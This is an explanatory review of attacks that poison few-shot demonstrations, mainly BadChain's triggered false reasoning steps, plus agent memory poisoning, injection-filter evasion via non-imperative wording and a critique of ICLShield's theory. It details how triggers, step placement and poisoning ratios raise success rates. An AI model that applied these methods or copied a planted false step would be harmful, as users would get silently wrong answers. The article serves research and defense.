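# Poisoned few-shot demonstrations: attacks on model reasoning and defenses against them

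## How worked examples steer a model, and who can tamper with them

A large language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples placed ahead of a question. Each solved example is a demonstration, and the picking-up is in-context learning: the model adapts to the examples as it reads the prompt, while its weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay as they were. A poisoned demonstration is one that somebody has written or altered in order to steer the answers that follow. Here is a short prompt with two demonstrations, both harmless, and an open question:

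> A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 4 boxes? Each box holds 12 pencils, so 4 boxes hold 4 × 12 = 48. The answer is 48.
>
> A tray holds 6 eggs. How many eggs are on 5 trays after 2 eggs break? Five trays hold 5 × 6 = 30 eggs, and 30 − 2 = 28. The answer is 28.
>
> A shelf holds 9 books. How many books are on 7 shelves when 3 books are out on loan?

A model that continues this text will most likely write 7 × 9 = 63, then 63 − 3 = 60, and finish with "The answer is 60." It follows the pattern set by the demonstrations, even though no instruction tells it to show its working or end with that phrase. The written steps between question and answer are called the chain of thought. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a demonstration as a list [q, x₁, …, x_M, a], where q is the question, x₁ to x_M are the reasoning steps and a is the answer. A prompt is several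 such lists followed by a new question.

Now suppose an attacker changes the egg solution so that, after reaching 28, it adds one for each tray and gets 33. A model that copies this pattern will add one for each shelf and answer 67. It has copied the extra step rather than the number 33, so the attack can affect questions that the attacker has never seen.

A developer may choose the demonstrations by hand, or a program may draw them at random from a larger set. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the random case. The program may instead use retrieval, which means searching a store for items that resemble the new question and pasting the best matches into the prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this as context that a system builds at run time for each query from outside sources such as documents and web pages. For the shelf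 question, the program would retrieve stored solutions about shelves and loans, which could reach the model without anyone having read them.

### What counts as a poisoned demonstration

A poisoned demonstration is text that appears in the prompt as a solved example and that somebody wrote or altered to steer the model's later answers. The answer in the example can be correct. ICLPoison, an attack by He and colleagues, changes words or characters in each example's question, or adds a few tokens to the end of the question, but leaves every label unchanged. A demonstration that the model ignores is still poisoned, although the attack has failed.

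The word "poisoning" comes from attacks on training, and some papers still use it only for those. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts only attacks on training or fine-tuning, so its definition excludes poisoned demonstrations, which target a finished model. Other papers use one term for attacks at either stage and specify which stage they mean. *Critical-CoT* (2026), a paper on defenses, separates attacks through in-context learning from attacks through fine-tuning, and *Thought-Transfer* (2026) refers to test-time and train-time poisoning.

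An attacker can plant much the same material in fine-tuning data or in a prompt: a question with a trigger (a word, phrase or symbol that switches on the behavior the attacker wants), a false step and a wrong answer. In fine-tuning data, it changes the model's weights, so the behavior persists in later conversations. In a prompt, it does not change the weights, as the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes, and it works only while it is there, so deleting the example ends the attack. But a scan of the model for hidden behavior will find nothing, because the model itself is unaltered. Xiang and colleagues make this point about existing backdoor defenses, which mostly monitor training or repair a compromised model.

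Prompt injection gives the model an instruction. In NIST's terms, direct injection comes from the system's main user, whose text competes with higher-trust instructions such as the developer's. Indirect injection comes from a third party who plants instructions in a web page, e-mail or document that the model will read. Both work because a language model receives data and instructions through one channel. A poisoned demonstration arrives through the same channel but need not contain an instruction. It shows a way of solving a problem, and the attack relies on the model imitating it. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes "passive" attacks, which plant rules or instructions for the model to follow, from "active" attacks, which plant examples from which it generalizes a flawed pattern. NIST, however, classes the poisoning of a knowledge base as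 indirect prompt injection, so a false solution planted there would probably count as injection too.

The distinction matters because filters for prompt injection look for commands. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) tested four such filters on attacks against agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with tools and often keep a memory of past work. The best filter, PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injected prompts, caught 84.44% of attacks with recognizable markers such as explicit commands and 42.50% of attacks without them. The attacks without markers include forged records of past successes, which are the closest to poisoned demonstrations, but also plain false facts and planted procedures.

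Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, ran the same tool on a different underlying model and found a wider gap. The tool flagged 85% of payloads worded as orders and 6% of those worded as descriptions or polite requests. Their payloads were messages to an office assistant, so the 6% can't serve as an estimate for worked solutions, but the gap shows how heavily such a check can depend on an authoritative tone.

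An honest mistake can mislead a model just as well as a deliberate one. If a volunteer had accidentally added one egg per tray, the text would be identical to the attacker's version, and the model would still answer 67. Nobody can tell from the solution whether the error was deliberate, but intent affects what a defender should expect. Unlike someone making an honest mistake, an attacker picks examples that the system is likely to fetch, keeps the error consistent so that the model can learn it, and tries again when a filter catches the first version.

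Real documents can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a retrieved solution to a shelf problem might contain the false step and also a sentence telling the reader to apply the same correction to every later problem. The document is both a poisoned demonstration and an attempted injection if an attacker wrote it, but a mistake with bad advice if a confused teacher did. To find out which part shifts the model's answers, an experimenter can test the document once with the sentence deleted and once with the sentence restored and the step corrected. The answers may shift in both tests.

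An imperative sentence is not necessarily an injection, since worked solutions are full of them ("multiply both sides by 3"). Siu, He and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* with a web recipe that says to bake at 350°F, which an agent should do if its user asked it to follow the recipe. In their account, indirect injection requires both that the agent follows an instruction from a source without authority and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Adding a phantom book for every shelf does not serve the task, unlike multiplying both sides by 3.

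Siu and colleagues count an input as an instruction if it caused the action. This is awkward for the hard case, because the false step then counts as an instruction even with the extra sentence deleted, and every successful poisoned demonstration from an outside source becomes a kind of injection. They concede that the test gives a yes-or-no answer although influence comes in degrees, and that applying it requires first solving the problem of tracing which input caused what. Sorting inputs by form avoids the difficulty. An order tells the model what to do, a demonstration shows a problem solved, and one document can do both. Siu and colleagues also list memory poisoning as a separate attack, in which malicious information enters an agent's memory and later corrupts its decisions. That term describes a route by which both orders and examples can reach the model.

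### What an attacker can control

Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole prompt, rewriting some of the demonstrations and adding the trigger to the user's question. They suggest two ways this could happen: the user buys a prompt from a malicious prompt-writing service, or someone compromises the chatbot or a formatting tool and intercepts the text on its way to the model. This is a strong assumption, because someone who can edit the question in transit may well be able to edit the answer too, and would then have little need of demonstrations. *Thought-Transfer* raises a similar objection to test-time attacks in general, that each one needs some form of access while the system is running. The setting is still useful for laboratory study because the poisoned examples reach the model unchanged. The attacker also doesn't need to see the model's weights, so the method applies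 to commercial models that outsiders can only query.

Tampering with a shared template gives an attacker less control over any one conversation but reaches more people. Many applications put a fixed block of text, the system prompt, before every user's question, and this block can include demonstrations. Hu and colleagues describe attacks that corrupt a developer's system prompt, and others that hide in the prompts of customized models, which one person configures and others use. One edit to the template affects every question sent through it. But the attacker does not write those questions, so a trigger has to be something that users will type on their own.

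An attacker who controls only some records in a store has even less power. He et al. assume an attacker who can edit only the examples for one task (reviews of a particular brand, say) and who does not know the test questions, the model, or the number and layout of examples in the prompt. The attacker prepares the changes on an open model and relies on them to work on the target model too. If the system uses retrieval, a poisoned record also has no effect until a search selects it.

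Attackers get the record into the store in different ways. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that an attacker who writes records directly does not need to get the agent to store anything, but must already have write access. Torres and colleagues, and Dash and colleagues, study an attacker without write access, who leaves an e-mail, document or web page where the agent will read it and perhaps save it. NIST calls this capability resource control.

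In principle, the attacker who needs the least access only types ordinary queries. In MINJA, an attack that *MEMORY Wins All* summarizes, the agent records the attacker's intended entry while answering such queries. The access needed in practice depends on the product. Torres and colleagues call the attack impractical against a personal assistant because the attacker would need the user's credentials. An ordinary account might be enough where many customers share one agent and one memory store, but Dash and colleagues' results do not cover that case because their study excludes shared stores.

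### What an attacker wants, and how to measure it

Some attackers want the model to give a chosen answer on triggered questions only. In the shelf example, the extra step would appear only when the question contains a certain phrase. Others want a chosen habit on ordinary questions, with no trigger. For instance, an agent might always skip a check because a forged record shows an earlier task going well without it. Still others just want to make the model worse at a task. An attack of this kind by He and colleagues lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, then a leading model, by 10% in their tests.

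The attacker's choice affects what a victim can notice. A triggered attack leaves everyday work intact. A habit shows in everyday work but may seem reasonable. Degradation will show up if someone tests the model's accuracy.

Researchers mostly report two numbers, the attack success rate and clean accuracy. Fendley and colleagues define the attack success rate as the average of a success function over the tampered test questions. The function scores each output 1 if the attacker's behavior appears and 0 if it does not, though intermediate scores are possible. Only the attacker's chosen answer counts as a success, unless the attacker will accept any wrong answer. In that case every error counts, including those the model would have made anyway, so the rate is hard to interpret without the error rate before the attack. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered questions that the model answers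 correctly. For a triggered attack, it shows whether ordinary users would notice anything. For an attack meant to degrade the model generally, the fall in accuracy on ordinary questions measures the attack's success.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate can each be badly misleading alone. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Xiang and colleagues' poisoned demonstrations left GPT-4's clean accuracy at 90.9%, compared with 91.2% without an attack. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed an attack that succeeded on 97.0% of triggered questions. Xiang and colleagues then tried a defense that scrambles the words across all the reasoning steps in each demonstration. It reduced attack success to 0.4%, but when they applied it to harmless demonstrations, accuracy fell to 53.5%. The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense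 questions, the same defense lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points.

The definition of attack success rate also varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Xiang and colleagues report two versions. One is the share of responses that include the planted step, and the other is the share whose final answer is exactly the one the attacker wanted. In one experiment with Llama 2 on MATH, a set of competition problems, these rates were 82.4% and 5.0%. The second was so low because the model was poor at the underlying mathematics and seldom produced the correct number for the planted step to alter.

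Dash and colleagues instead count an attack as successful when the malicious content reaches the agent's memory, even if it never affects behavior. Their retrieval success rate is the share of those stored entries that influence a later session. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. For forged records of past successes, the attack success rate was 31.67% on OpenClaw and 73.33% on HERMES, and the retrieval success rate was 11.72% and 35.45%. Multiplying the two rates for each agent gives the share of attempts that changed later behavior, about 4% on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES.

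## False steps tied to a trigger

The simplest way to tie a wrong answer to a trigger is to add the trigger to the questions in some demonstrations and change their answers. Boxin Wang and colleagues did this in 2023, and it worked on simple tasks such as judging whether a review is favorable. Xiang and colleagues found that it failed on problems that take several steps to solve. Their attack, BadChain, also adds a false step to the worked solution, so that the wrong answer follows from the text before it.

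If a clean demonstration is [q, x₁, …, x_M, a], the poisoned version is

> [q + t, x₁, …, x_M, x*, ã]

Here t is the trigger, x* is the added step, called the backdoor reasoning step, and ã is the answer that follows from it. The original steps x₁ to x_M remain, and all are correct.

In one demonstration from the GPT-4 experiments, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The clean solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. In the poisoned version, the question ends with an odd phrase unrelated to the problem. The solution still reaches 39, but then repeats part of the phrase and multiplies 39 by 2.1 to get a final answer of 81.9.

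Three more demonstrations in the same prompt contain the trigger phrase and multiply the correct answer by 2.1. The other four omit the phrase and end with the correct answer. The attacker then adds the phrase to the user's question. If the attack works, the model solves the problem correctly, multiplies the result by 2.1 and reports the product. Without the phrase, the model should follow the four clean demonstrations and answer correctly.

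The false step takes other forms outside arithmetic. On the multiple-choice questions of CSQA, it moves the answer one letter forward. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, it reverses the answer. On Letter, where the task is to join the last letters of several words, it reverses the order of the letters. The step does not have to make sense. In one poisoned CSQA demonstration, the correct choice is E, the last option, and the solution moves it to F, which is not on the list.

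### How often it worked

Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They used six benchmarks: GSM8K, CSQA, StrategyQA, Letter, another set of word problems called ASDiv, and algebra questions from the three easiest levels of MATH. The trigger was either a few symbols resembling a face or a rare phrase. They tried both standard prompting, which takes one worked solution, and majority voting (also called self-consistency), which samples ten solutions and takes the most common answer.

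That makes 24 combinations for each model. The middle column below gives the paper's reported average success, which counts responses containing the backdoor reasoning step. The other two columns come from averaging the paper's individual results in the same way.

| Model | Accuracy with no attack | False step appears | Exact target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 58% | 76.6% | 38% |
| PaLM 2 | 66% | 87.1% | 56% |
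| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 85.1% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 97.0% | 83% |

The gap between the last two columns comes from the models' own mistakes, and it is largest for Llama 2 on MATH (82.4% against 5.0%). About half of Llama 2's false steps and about 86% of GPT-4's led to the exact target, and for every model this share is close to its ordinary accuracy. The last column matters more to an attacker who needs a particular answer, but the middle column is the better guide to the harm, because a user gets a wrong answer whether or not it matches the target.

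Majority voting did not help. The false step appeared at least as often with voting as without it in 41 of 48 comparisons. Xiang and colleagues say this is because voting makes better use of the model's reasoning ability. A simpler explanation is that all ten solutions come from the same poisoned prompt, so if most of them contain the false step, the vote will favor it. Prompting the model to split the problem into sub-questions did not help much either. The false step still appeared in 62.2% of Llama 2's responses on GSM8K, compared with 65.7% under standard prompting.

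Accuracy on questions without the trigger usually stayed about the same. But on GSM8K, the phrase version of the attack cut Llama 2's accuracy on these questions from 49.6% to 30.5%, and on MATH, the symbol version cut GPT-3.5's from 59.6% to 42.6%. Someone who checked accuracy regularly would probably notice drops of that size.

### Why the added step matters

To isolate the effect of the false step, Xiang and colleagues ran the 2023 attack on the same benchmarks. That attack adds the trigger and changes the answer but includes no false step. By their main measure, its success never exceeded 18.3%, and poisoning more of the demonstrations did not raise it. They scored its success on StrategyQA as zero. Up to 42.4% of answers there matched the attacker's target, but the target is the opposite of the correct answer, so every ordinary mistake matches it.

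The chocolate problem shows why a wrong answer alone teaches the model so little. Without the extra step, the solution reaches 39 but gives 81.9 as the answer. A second example goes from 5 to 10.5 and a third from 6 to 12.6. The ratio is always 2.1, but it is never stated, so the model would have to infer the rule by comparing examples. It would then have to contradict its own working, because a solution that has just reached 60 normally ends with 60. The false step removes both difficulties, because the model only has to copy one short line and the wrong answer follows naturally from it.

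Xiang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain the trigger phrase while it solved the problems. When the demonstrations included the false step, the model usually described the phrase as a signal for an extra operation that would not normally apply. Without the step, it found no significant role for the phrase, although it noticed that some answers had been changed inconsistently. These explanations agree with the success rates, though a model's account of its own behavior is not firm evidence of what caused it.

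GPT-4 could also recognize the rule without using it in its final answer. In one case it explained the multiplication correctly but left it out of its solution. In another it computed the attacker's answer, 126%, and rejected it because such a percentage made no sense in the problem. The request for an explanation may have contributed to the attack's failure in the first case, since it made the question look different from the demonstrations.

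In an example from *Critical-CoT*, by contrast, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, solved a problem about toys, reached 9, and then multiplied by 5 because of the trigger. When the model was asked whether its reasoning contradicted its answer, its response described the multiplication rule as arbitrary but consistently applied. A check for contradictions misses this kind of error because the false step makes the answer consistent with the working.

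The position of the false step also affects how often the attack succeeds. In *STAR*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) moved the distortion from the end of the reasoning to the beginning to test whether an attacker could evade their detector this way. Across four Llama and Qwen models and five benchmarks, the attack's success rate fell in 18 of the 20 combinations, in one case by 87.2 percentage points. On GSM8K the falls ranged from 20.0 to 51.6 points. Park and colleagues conclude that an early distortion damages the coherence of the solution. In the original attack, the model can solve the problem in its usual way before the distortion appears.

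### Where the trigger has to be

In the main experiments, the trigger came at the end of the question in both the demonstrations and the user's prompt. Xiang and colleagues then moved it in the user's prompt only, using the symbol trigger on GPT-4 and 100 questions from each benchmark. On GSM8K, the rate at which the false step appeared fell from 97% to 6% with the trigger in the middle of the question and to 10% with it at the beginning. The rate also fell sharply on ASDiv, to 17% with the trigger in the middle and 27% at the beginning. It fell less on MATH, to 46% and 75% respectively.

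The results were quite different on the other three benchmarks. The false step still appeared in at least 91% of responses wherever the trigger was placed, but when it was in the middle of a CSQA question, only 22% of answers matched the exact target. So the model can learn to add an extra step when the trigger is present and still often fail to carry it out as the attacker intended.

Matching the trigger's position in the demonstrations and the user's question does not guarantee success. The attack was clearly weaker with the trigger at the beginning of both than at the end of both. The choice of symbols mattered less, since the attack also succeeded often on GPT-4 with three other short, meaningless strings.

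The attacker must also choose how many demonstrations to poison. On GPT-4, the attack's success rate generally rose with the proportion poisoned, but clean accuracy dropped to nearly zero when few clean demonstrations were left. Clean demonstrations therefore help the attacker by showing the model when to leave out the false step. Twenty test questions were enough to find a good proportion, so tuning the attack takes little work.

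CSQA was an exception on GPT-4, where the attack's success rate dipped when four or five of the seven demonstrations were poisoned. Xiang and colleagues replaced the demonstrations one at a time and traced the dip to a single example. They suspect a link to something in GPT-4's training data, which they could not check. If one harmless-looking example can change the result this much, a success rate measured with one set of demonstrations may not hold for another.

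### Getting the trigger into the question

BadChain requires the trigger to appear in the user's question as well as in the poisoned demonstrations, but users have no reason to type a face made of symbols. Xiang and colleagues say the prompt-writing service or interceptor in their attack scenario would add the trigger. Park and colleagues say customized versions of commercial models could also do this.

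An attacker with that access could often edit the answer directly, but BadChain saves them some work. The model writes a full solution that leads to the wrong answer, so the attacker does not have to solve the problem or rewrite the working to match.

An attacker who controls only the demonstrations could choose a trigger phrase that people already use. When Xiang and colleagues prompted PaLM 2 for rare phrases, its output included "In the year 2023," which many users might have typed at the time. But the researchers always inserted the trigger themselves, whereas real users would put such a phrase wherever it fit the sentence. If the GSM8K result for the symbol trigger carries over to ordinary phrases, the attack would then mostly fail on arithmetic. It might still work on tasks like StrategyQA, where the trigger's position hardly mattered.

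Another objection is that a person reading the output would notice the false step, since an answer such as 81.9 chocolates is implausible. Xiang and colleagues answer that people often ask a model for help because they cannot solve the problem themselves, that some outputs go straight to another program, and that someone labeling a large dataset will read only a sample. This reply is strongest for problems whose answers have no obvious limits. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an economic output forecast in which the correct figure, 20.8284, is multiplied by 2.1. A reader who doesn't know the correct figure might well accept the result. All three cases concern the model's output, but people can also check the demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues note that rigorous scrutiny there limits the attack.

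### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 was both the most accurate model without an attack and the one that produced the false step most often. On GSM8K, it also needed only four poisoned demonstrations out of eight, while Llama 2 needed six. But PaLM 2 was less accurate than GPT-3.5 and slightly more susceptible. The four models also come from three developers and differ in many ways besides reasoning ability.

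Comparing sizes within one family removes some of those differences. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, covers five Llama models and reports a clear link between size and vulnerability, particularly on GSM8K. In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from tests on OpenAI, Llama and Vicuna models. In *Thought Purity*, Xue, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with an ordinary Llama model of the same size. The table gives GSM8K results from all three, without any defense.

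| Source | Model | Accuracy with no attack | False step appears | Exact target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 82.5% | 8.6% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 34.0% | 81.1% | 15.8% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 50.0% | 94.7% | 38.7% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 51.9% | 96.4% | 44.8% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 99.2% | 84.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 22.9% | 48.1% | 8.4% |
| | Vicuna 13B | 26.7% | 66.4% | 9.9% |
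| | Vicuna 33B | 35.9% | 63.4% | 24.4% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 57.3% | 79.4% | 58.0% |
| | GPT-4o | 72.5% | 80.2% | 73.3% |
| Xue and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 73.0% | 83.8% | 38.0% |
| | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 77.0% | 29.4% | 22.2% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 85.8% | 62.8% | 55.3% |

The false-step column is a fairer test of the claim than the last column, which shows how often models gave the exact target. Giving the exact target depends on getting the original problem right, so that rate would rise with ability even if every model copied the false step equally often. The first two groups seem to support the claim, especially in the last column, but the differences are smaller in the false-step column. Llama 2 7B, which solved about a fifth of the problems, still produced the false step 82.5% of the time.

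The GSM8K results in *BackdoorLLM* have another weakness. Under attack, none of the five models answered more than 4.0% of untriggered questions correctly. As Xue and colleagues point out, the benchmark poisons all eight GSM8K demonstrations, so the model never sees an example without the false step. The result mostly shows how readily a model copies a step that appears in every example, whether or not the question contains the trigger.

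Liu and colleagues blame the same lack of clean examples for their GSM8K results, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each fell to 4.6%. Yet Xiang and colleagues also poisoned all eight demonstrations for GPT-3.5 in their symbol-trigger test, and its clean accuracy was still 69.0%. None of the papers explains the difference.

Outside GSM8K, model size does not reliably predict how often a model produces the false step. On StrategyQA in *BackdoorLLM*, larger Llama 2 models produced it less often, with rates of 95.0% at 7B, 77.3% at 13B and 57.3% at 70B. On CSQA, the rates for the same three models were 21.9%, 88.7% and 12.9%. The best evidence that more capable models are more susceptible comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, where GPT-4o was more susceptible on all five benchmarks. The gap was under one point on GSM8K but more than 50 on CSQA.

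In Liu and colleagues' tests, even GPT-4o produced the false step on only 30.8% of MATH questions, whereas Xiang and colleagues recorded 82.4% for the older GPT-4 with the symbol trigger. This gap does not show that GPT-4o is safer, because the two set-ups must differ in more than the model. Without an attack, GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K was 72.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests, far below the 91.2% that Xiang and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

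The 2026 figures in *Critical-CoT* suggest that LLaMA-2-13B was about as vulnerable as two stronger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B. Without an attack, LLaMA-2-13B scored 43.4% on GSM8K, compared with 93.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 97.5% for Qwen3-14B. With no defense, the false step appeared in 83.7% of responses from LLaMA-2-13B, 81.9% from GPT-OSS-20B and 86.7% from Qwen3-14B.

These figures are approximate. A separate comparison in the same paper gives GPT-OSS-20B an undefended rate of 86.7% to 90.4%, depending on the benchmark, which is inconsistent with the 81.9%. The paper also reports that LLaMA-2-13B reached the attacker's target in 78.5% of cases, which is surprisingly high for a model that solves fewer than half of the GSM8K problems. The likely reason is that *Critical-CoT* derives the target from the poisoned chain of thought, so a wrong intermediate number multiplied as instructed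 may count as a hit, which it would not under Xiang and colleagues' definition.

The results support a narrower claim than the original paper's. When better models copy the false step, they more often reach exactly the answer the attacker wanted, because they make fewer mistakes on the way. Whether they are also more likely to copy the step depends on the task, the model family and the demonstrations, so neither weak nor strong models are reliably safe from the attack.

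### Reasoning models

Xue and colleagues found mixed results when they tested the attack on models trained to reason at length before answering. They poisoned four of the eight GSM8K demonstrations and varied the trigger's position. R1-Distill-Llama 8B, a Llama model trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1, included the unjustified multiplication in 29.4% of responses, compared with 83.8% for the ordinary Llama model. Qwen3 8B fell between them on GSM8K but was the most susceptible of the three on the other benchmarks, reaching 90.2% on StrategyQA.

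Xue and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's stronger reasoning helps it find the link between the trigger and the extra step. That could explain why Qwen3 did worse than the R1 model, but not why the R1 model did so much better than ordinary Llama on GSM8K despite being slightly more accurate. They also did not adapt their tests to each model's thinking mode, so the results may not reflect how these models behave with long reasoning switched on.

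Long reasoning may also keep a false step from affecting the final answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attack that put corrupted reasoning into a model's training data. In most samples the answer did not match the thoughts, and it was surprisingly hard to make the backdoor appear in the answer. The same protection may not apply to BadChain, because the 2025 attack changed the model's weights and poisoned only the thoughts, while BadChain's demonstrations also show the wrong final answer.

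There appear to be no published tests of BadChain on the leading commercial reasoning models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B, the Qwen3 family and the distilled R1 model, all open-weight models released in 2025. Their rates on GSM8K run from 29.4% to 86.7%, too wide a range to predict how a current frontier model would respond.

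## Why models follow bad examples

A false step can spread to new answers only if the model takes more from the demonstrations than their layout. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave good reason to doubt that it does. Replacing the correct labels with random ones in prompts with 16 labeled examples lowered language models' accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks by no more than about 5 points. Other changes usually did more harm. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The demonstrations seemed mainly to show which answers were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out a reply. The model had already learned in training which answer went with which text.

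Random labels are a weak test, though, because a model can't learn a conflicting rule from them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped every label, so favorable reviews were always marked negative. They still scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would do worse than the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models hardly changed their answers. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never dropped clearly below guessing.

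Neither size nor instruction tuning reliably predicts whether a model will follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored models' tendency to follow them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

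*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about small models. Their answers matched the flipped label on 51.6% of one set of film reviews and 52.6% of another, about what guessing would give. The paper also stresses that no answer matched both the true label and the flipped label, but this isn't evidence either way, because the two always differ when there are only two labels.

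### Knowing the answer and giving another

Giving every demonstration the same label has a much stronger effect than labeling them at random. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models on classifying short descriptions of dogs and cats. After eight examples all labeled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was 12% or less in every model. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which scored 86% with balanced labels, 42% with seven "cat" labels out of eight, and 0% with eight. Some of the other models were barely above chance even with balanced labels, so their drop is weaker evidence. All six were base models, without the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In one tuned Llama model, using the normal chat format shrank the gap to 18 points.

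Liu also looked at which answer a small Llama model favored at each of its 16 layers. Around layers 9 to 11 it favored the correct answer almost every time, even with the misleading labels, but by layer 14 accuracy had dropped to zero. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had similarly found that correct and false demonstrations produced much the same predictions in the early layers, but that the predictions diverged sharply after a "critical layer". They traced part of the effect to some late-layer attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text. These heads copied false information from earlier demonstrations, and disabling them reduced the effect. So a model may work out the right answer internally and still give the wrong one.

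Whether a model copies bad examples also depends on how the prompt presents them. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed models eight pieces of reckless advice, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as excerpts from documents, then asked unrelated questions and counted misaligned replies. On a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of misaligned replies was higher with earlier answers than with documents, by 30.0 percentage points for financial advice and 31.6 points for advice about extreme sports. The documents alone produced a rate under 1%. In a separate test, an instruction to continue in the style of the financial documents raised the rate from zero to 68.0%.

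GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no such gap, but the experiment does show that the same text can be harmless as information and harmful as an example to imitate. It had no trigger and measured general conduct rather than errors in reasoning, so it doesn't show that these two models would resist BadChain.

### A task concept against an attack concept

*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most explicit theory of poisoned demonstrations. It builds on an older idea that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference. On this view, the model learned many "latent concepts" (roughly, possible tasks) in training. The demonstrations are evidence about which concept applies, and the model answers accordingly.

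Ren and colleagues propose that poisoned demonstrations activate two concepts at once, a task concept θ₁ and an attack concept θ₂. They call this the dual-learning hypothesis. If S is the set of demonstrations, x the question and y the output, then

> P(y | S, x) = P(y | x, θ₁) · P(θ₁ | S, x) + P(y | x, θ₂) · P(θ₂ | S, x)

Each half of the sum is the chance that a concept produces the output, multiplied by the weight that the model gives to that concept. What matters for the attack is the ratio of the two weights, which the paper calls the concept preference ratio. With m poisoned and n clean demonstrations, Bayes' theorem gives

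> R = P(θ₁ | S) / P(θ₂ | S) = prior ratio × (poisoned factor)ᵐ × (clean factor)ⁿ

The prior ratio says how much more plausible the task concept was before the model saw any demonstrations. The poisoned factor is the probability of a poisoned example's answer under the task concept divided by its probability under the attack concept. It is below 1, so each poisoned example shifts weight toward the attack. The clean factor is the same fraction for a clean example and should be at least 1. (The paper writes "proportional to" instead of an equals sign. The two sides are equal if the example questions themselves are equally likely under both concepts.)

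The paper's main theorem then says that the probability of a successful attack is at most 1/(R + 1). Suppose the prior ratio is 10, the poisoned factor 0.1 and the clean factor 1.5, and the prompt contains two poisoned examples. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves:

| Clean examples (n) | Ratio R | Bound 1/(R + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 0.1² = 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.10 × 1.5⁴ = 0.51 | 0.66 |
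| 8 | 0.10 × 1.5⁸ = 2.56 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.10 × 1.5¹² = 12.97 | 0.07 |

A third poisoned example would divide every ratio by ten, and offsetting it would take about six more clean examples. The practical advice is to add clean examples, as *ICLShield*'s defense of the same name does (see the section on inspecting and outvoting examples).

### Is the bound really a bound?

The proof in the paper's appendix does not establish an upper bound. Let R(x) be the ratio once the model has also seen a particular triggered question x. Under the paper's assumptions, the attack succeeds on that question with probability 1/(R(x) + 1). The appendix uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, to show that R(x) averages at least R over all such questions, and concludes that the success probability is at most 1/(R + 1).

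That doesn't follow, because a high average ratio is compatible with a very low ratio on some questions. With eight clean examples, the bound is 0.28. If the attack succeeds with probability 0.50 on half of the questions and 0.06 on the other half, the average success rate is 0.28, but half of the questions are well above the bound. The ratios on the two halves are 1 and about 15.7, so their average is about 8.3. Putting 8.3 into the formula gives 0.11, below the true average of 0.28. In general, by Jensen's inequality, applying the formula to the average ratio gives a lower bound on the average success rate, not an upper bound.

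The proof also assumes that the weights of the two concepts vary independently from question to question. If these are the only two concepts, their weights must add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises, and they can be independent only if they never vary.

Under the paper's remaining premises, the weights of the two concepts add up to 1, so the chance of success on a question equals the weight of the attack concept. The appendix also assumes that this weight, averaged over questions, equals the weight before the model sees any question. The average success rate is then exactly 1/(R + 1). In the example, 0.28 would therefore be the expected success rate, and a defender should not treat it as a worst case. The actual rate may be higher, because every question in an attack contains the trigger, which may shift weight toward the attack concept.

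### The other assumptions

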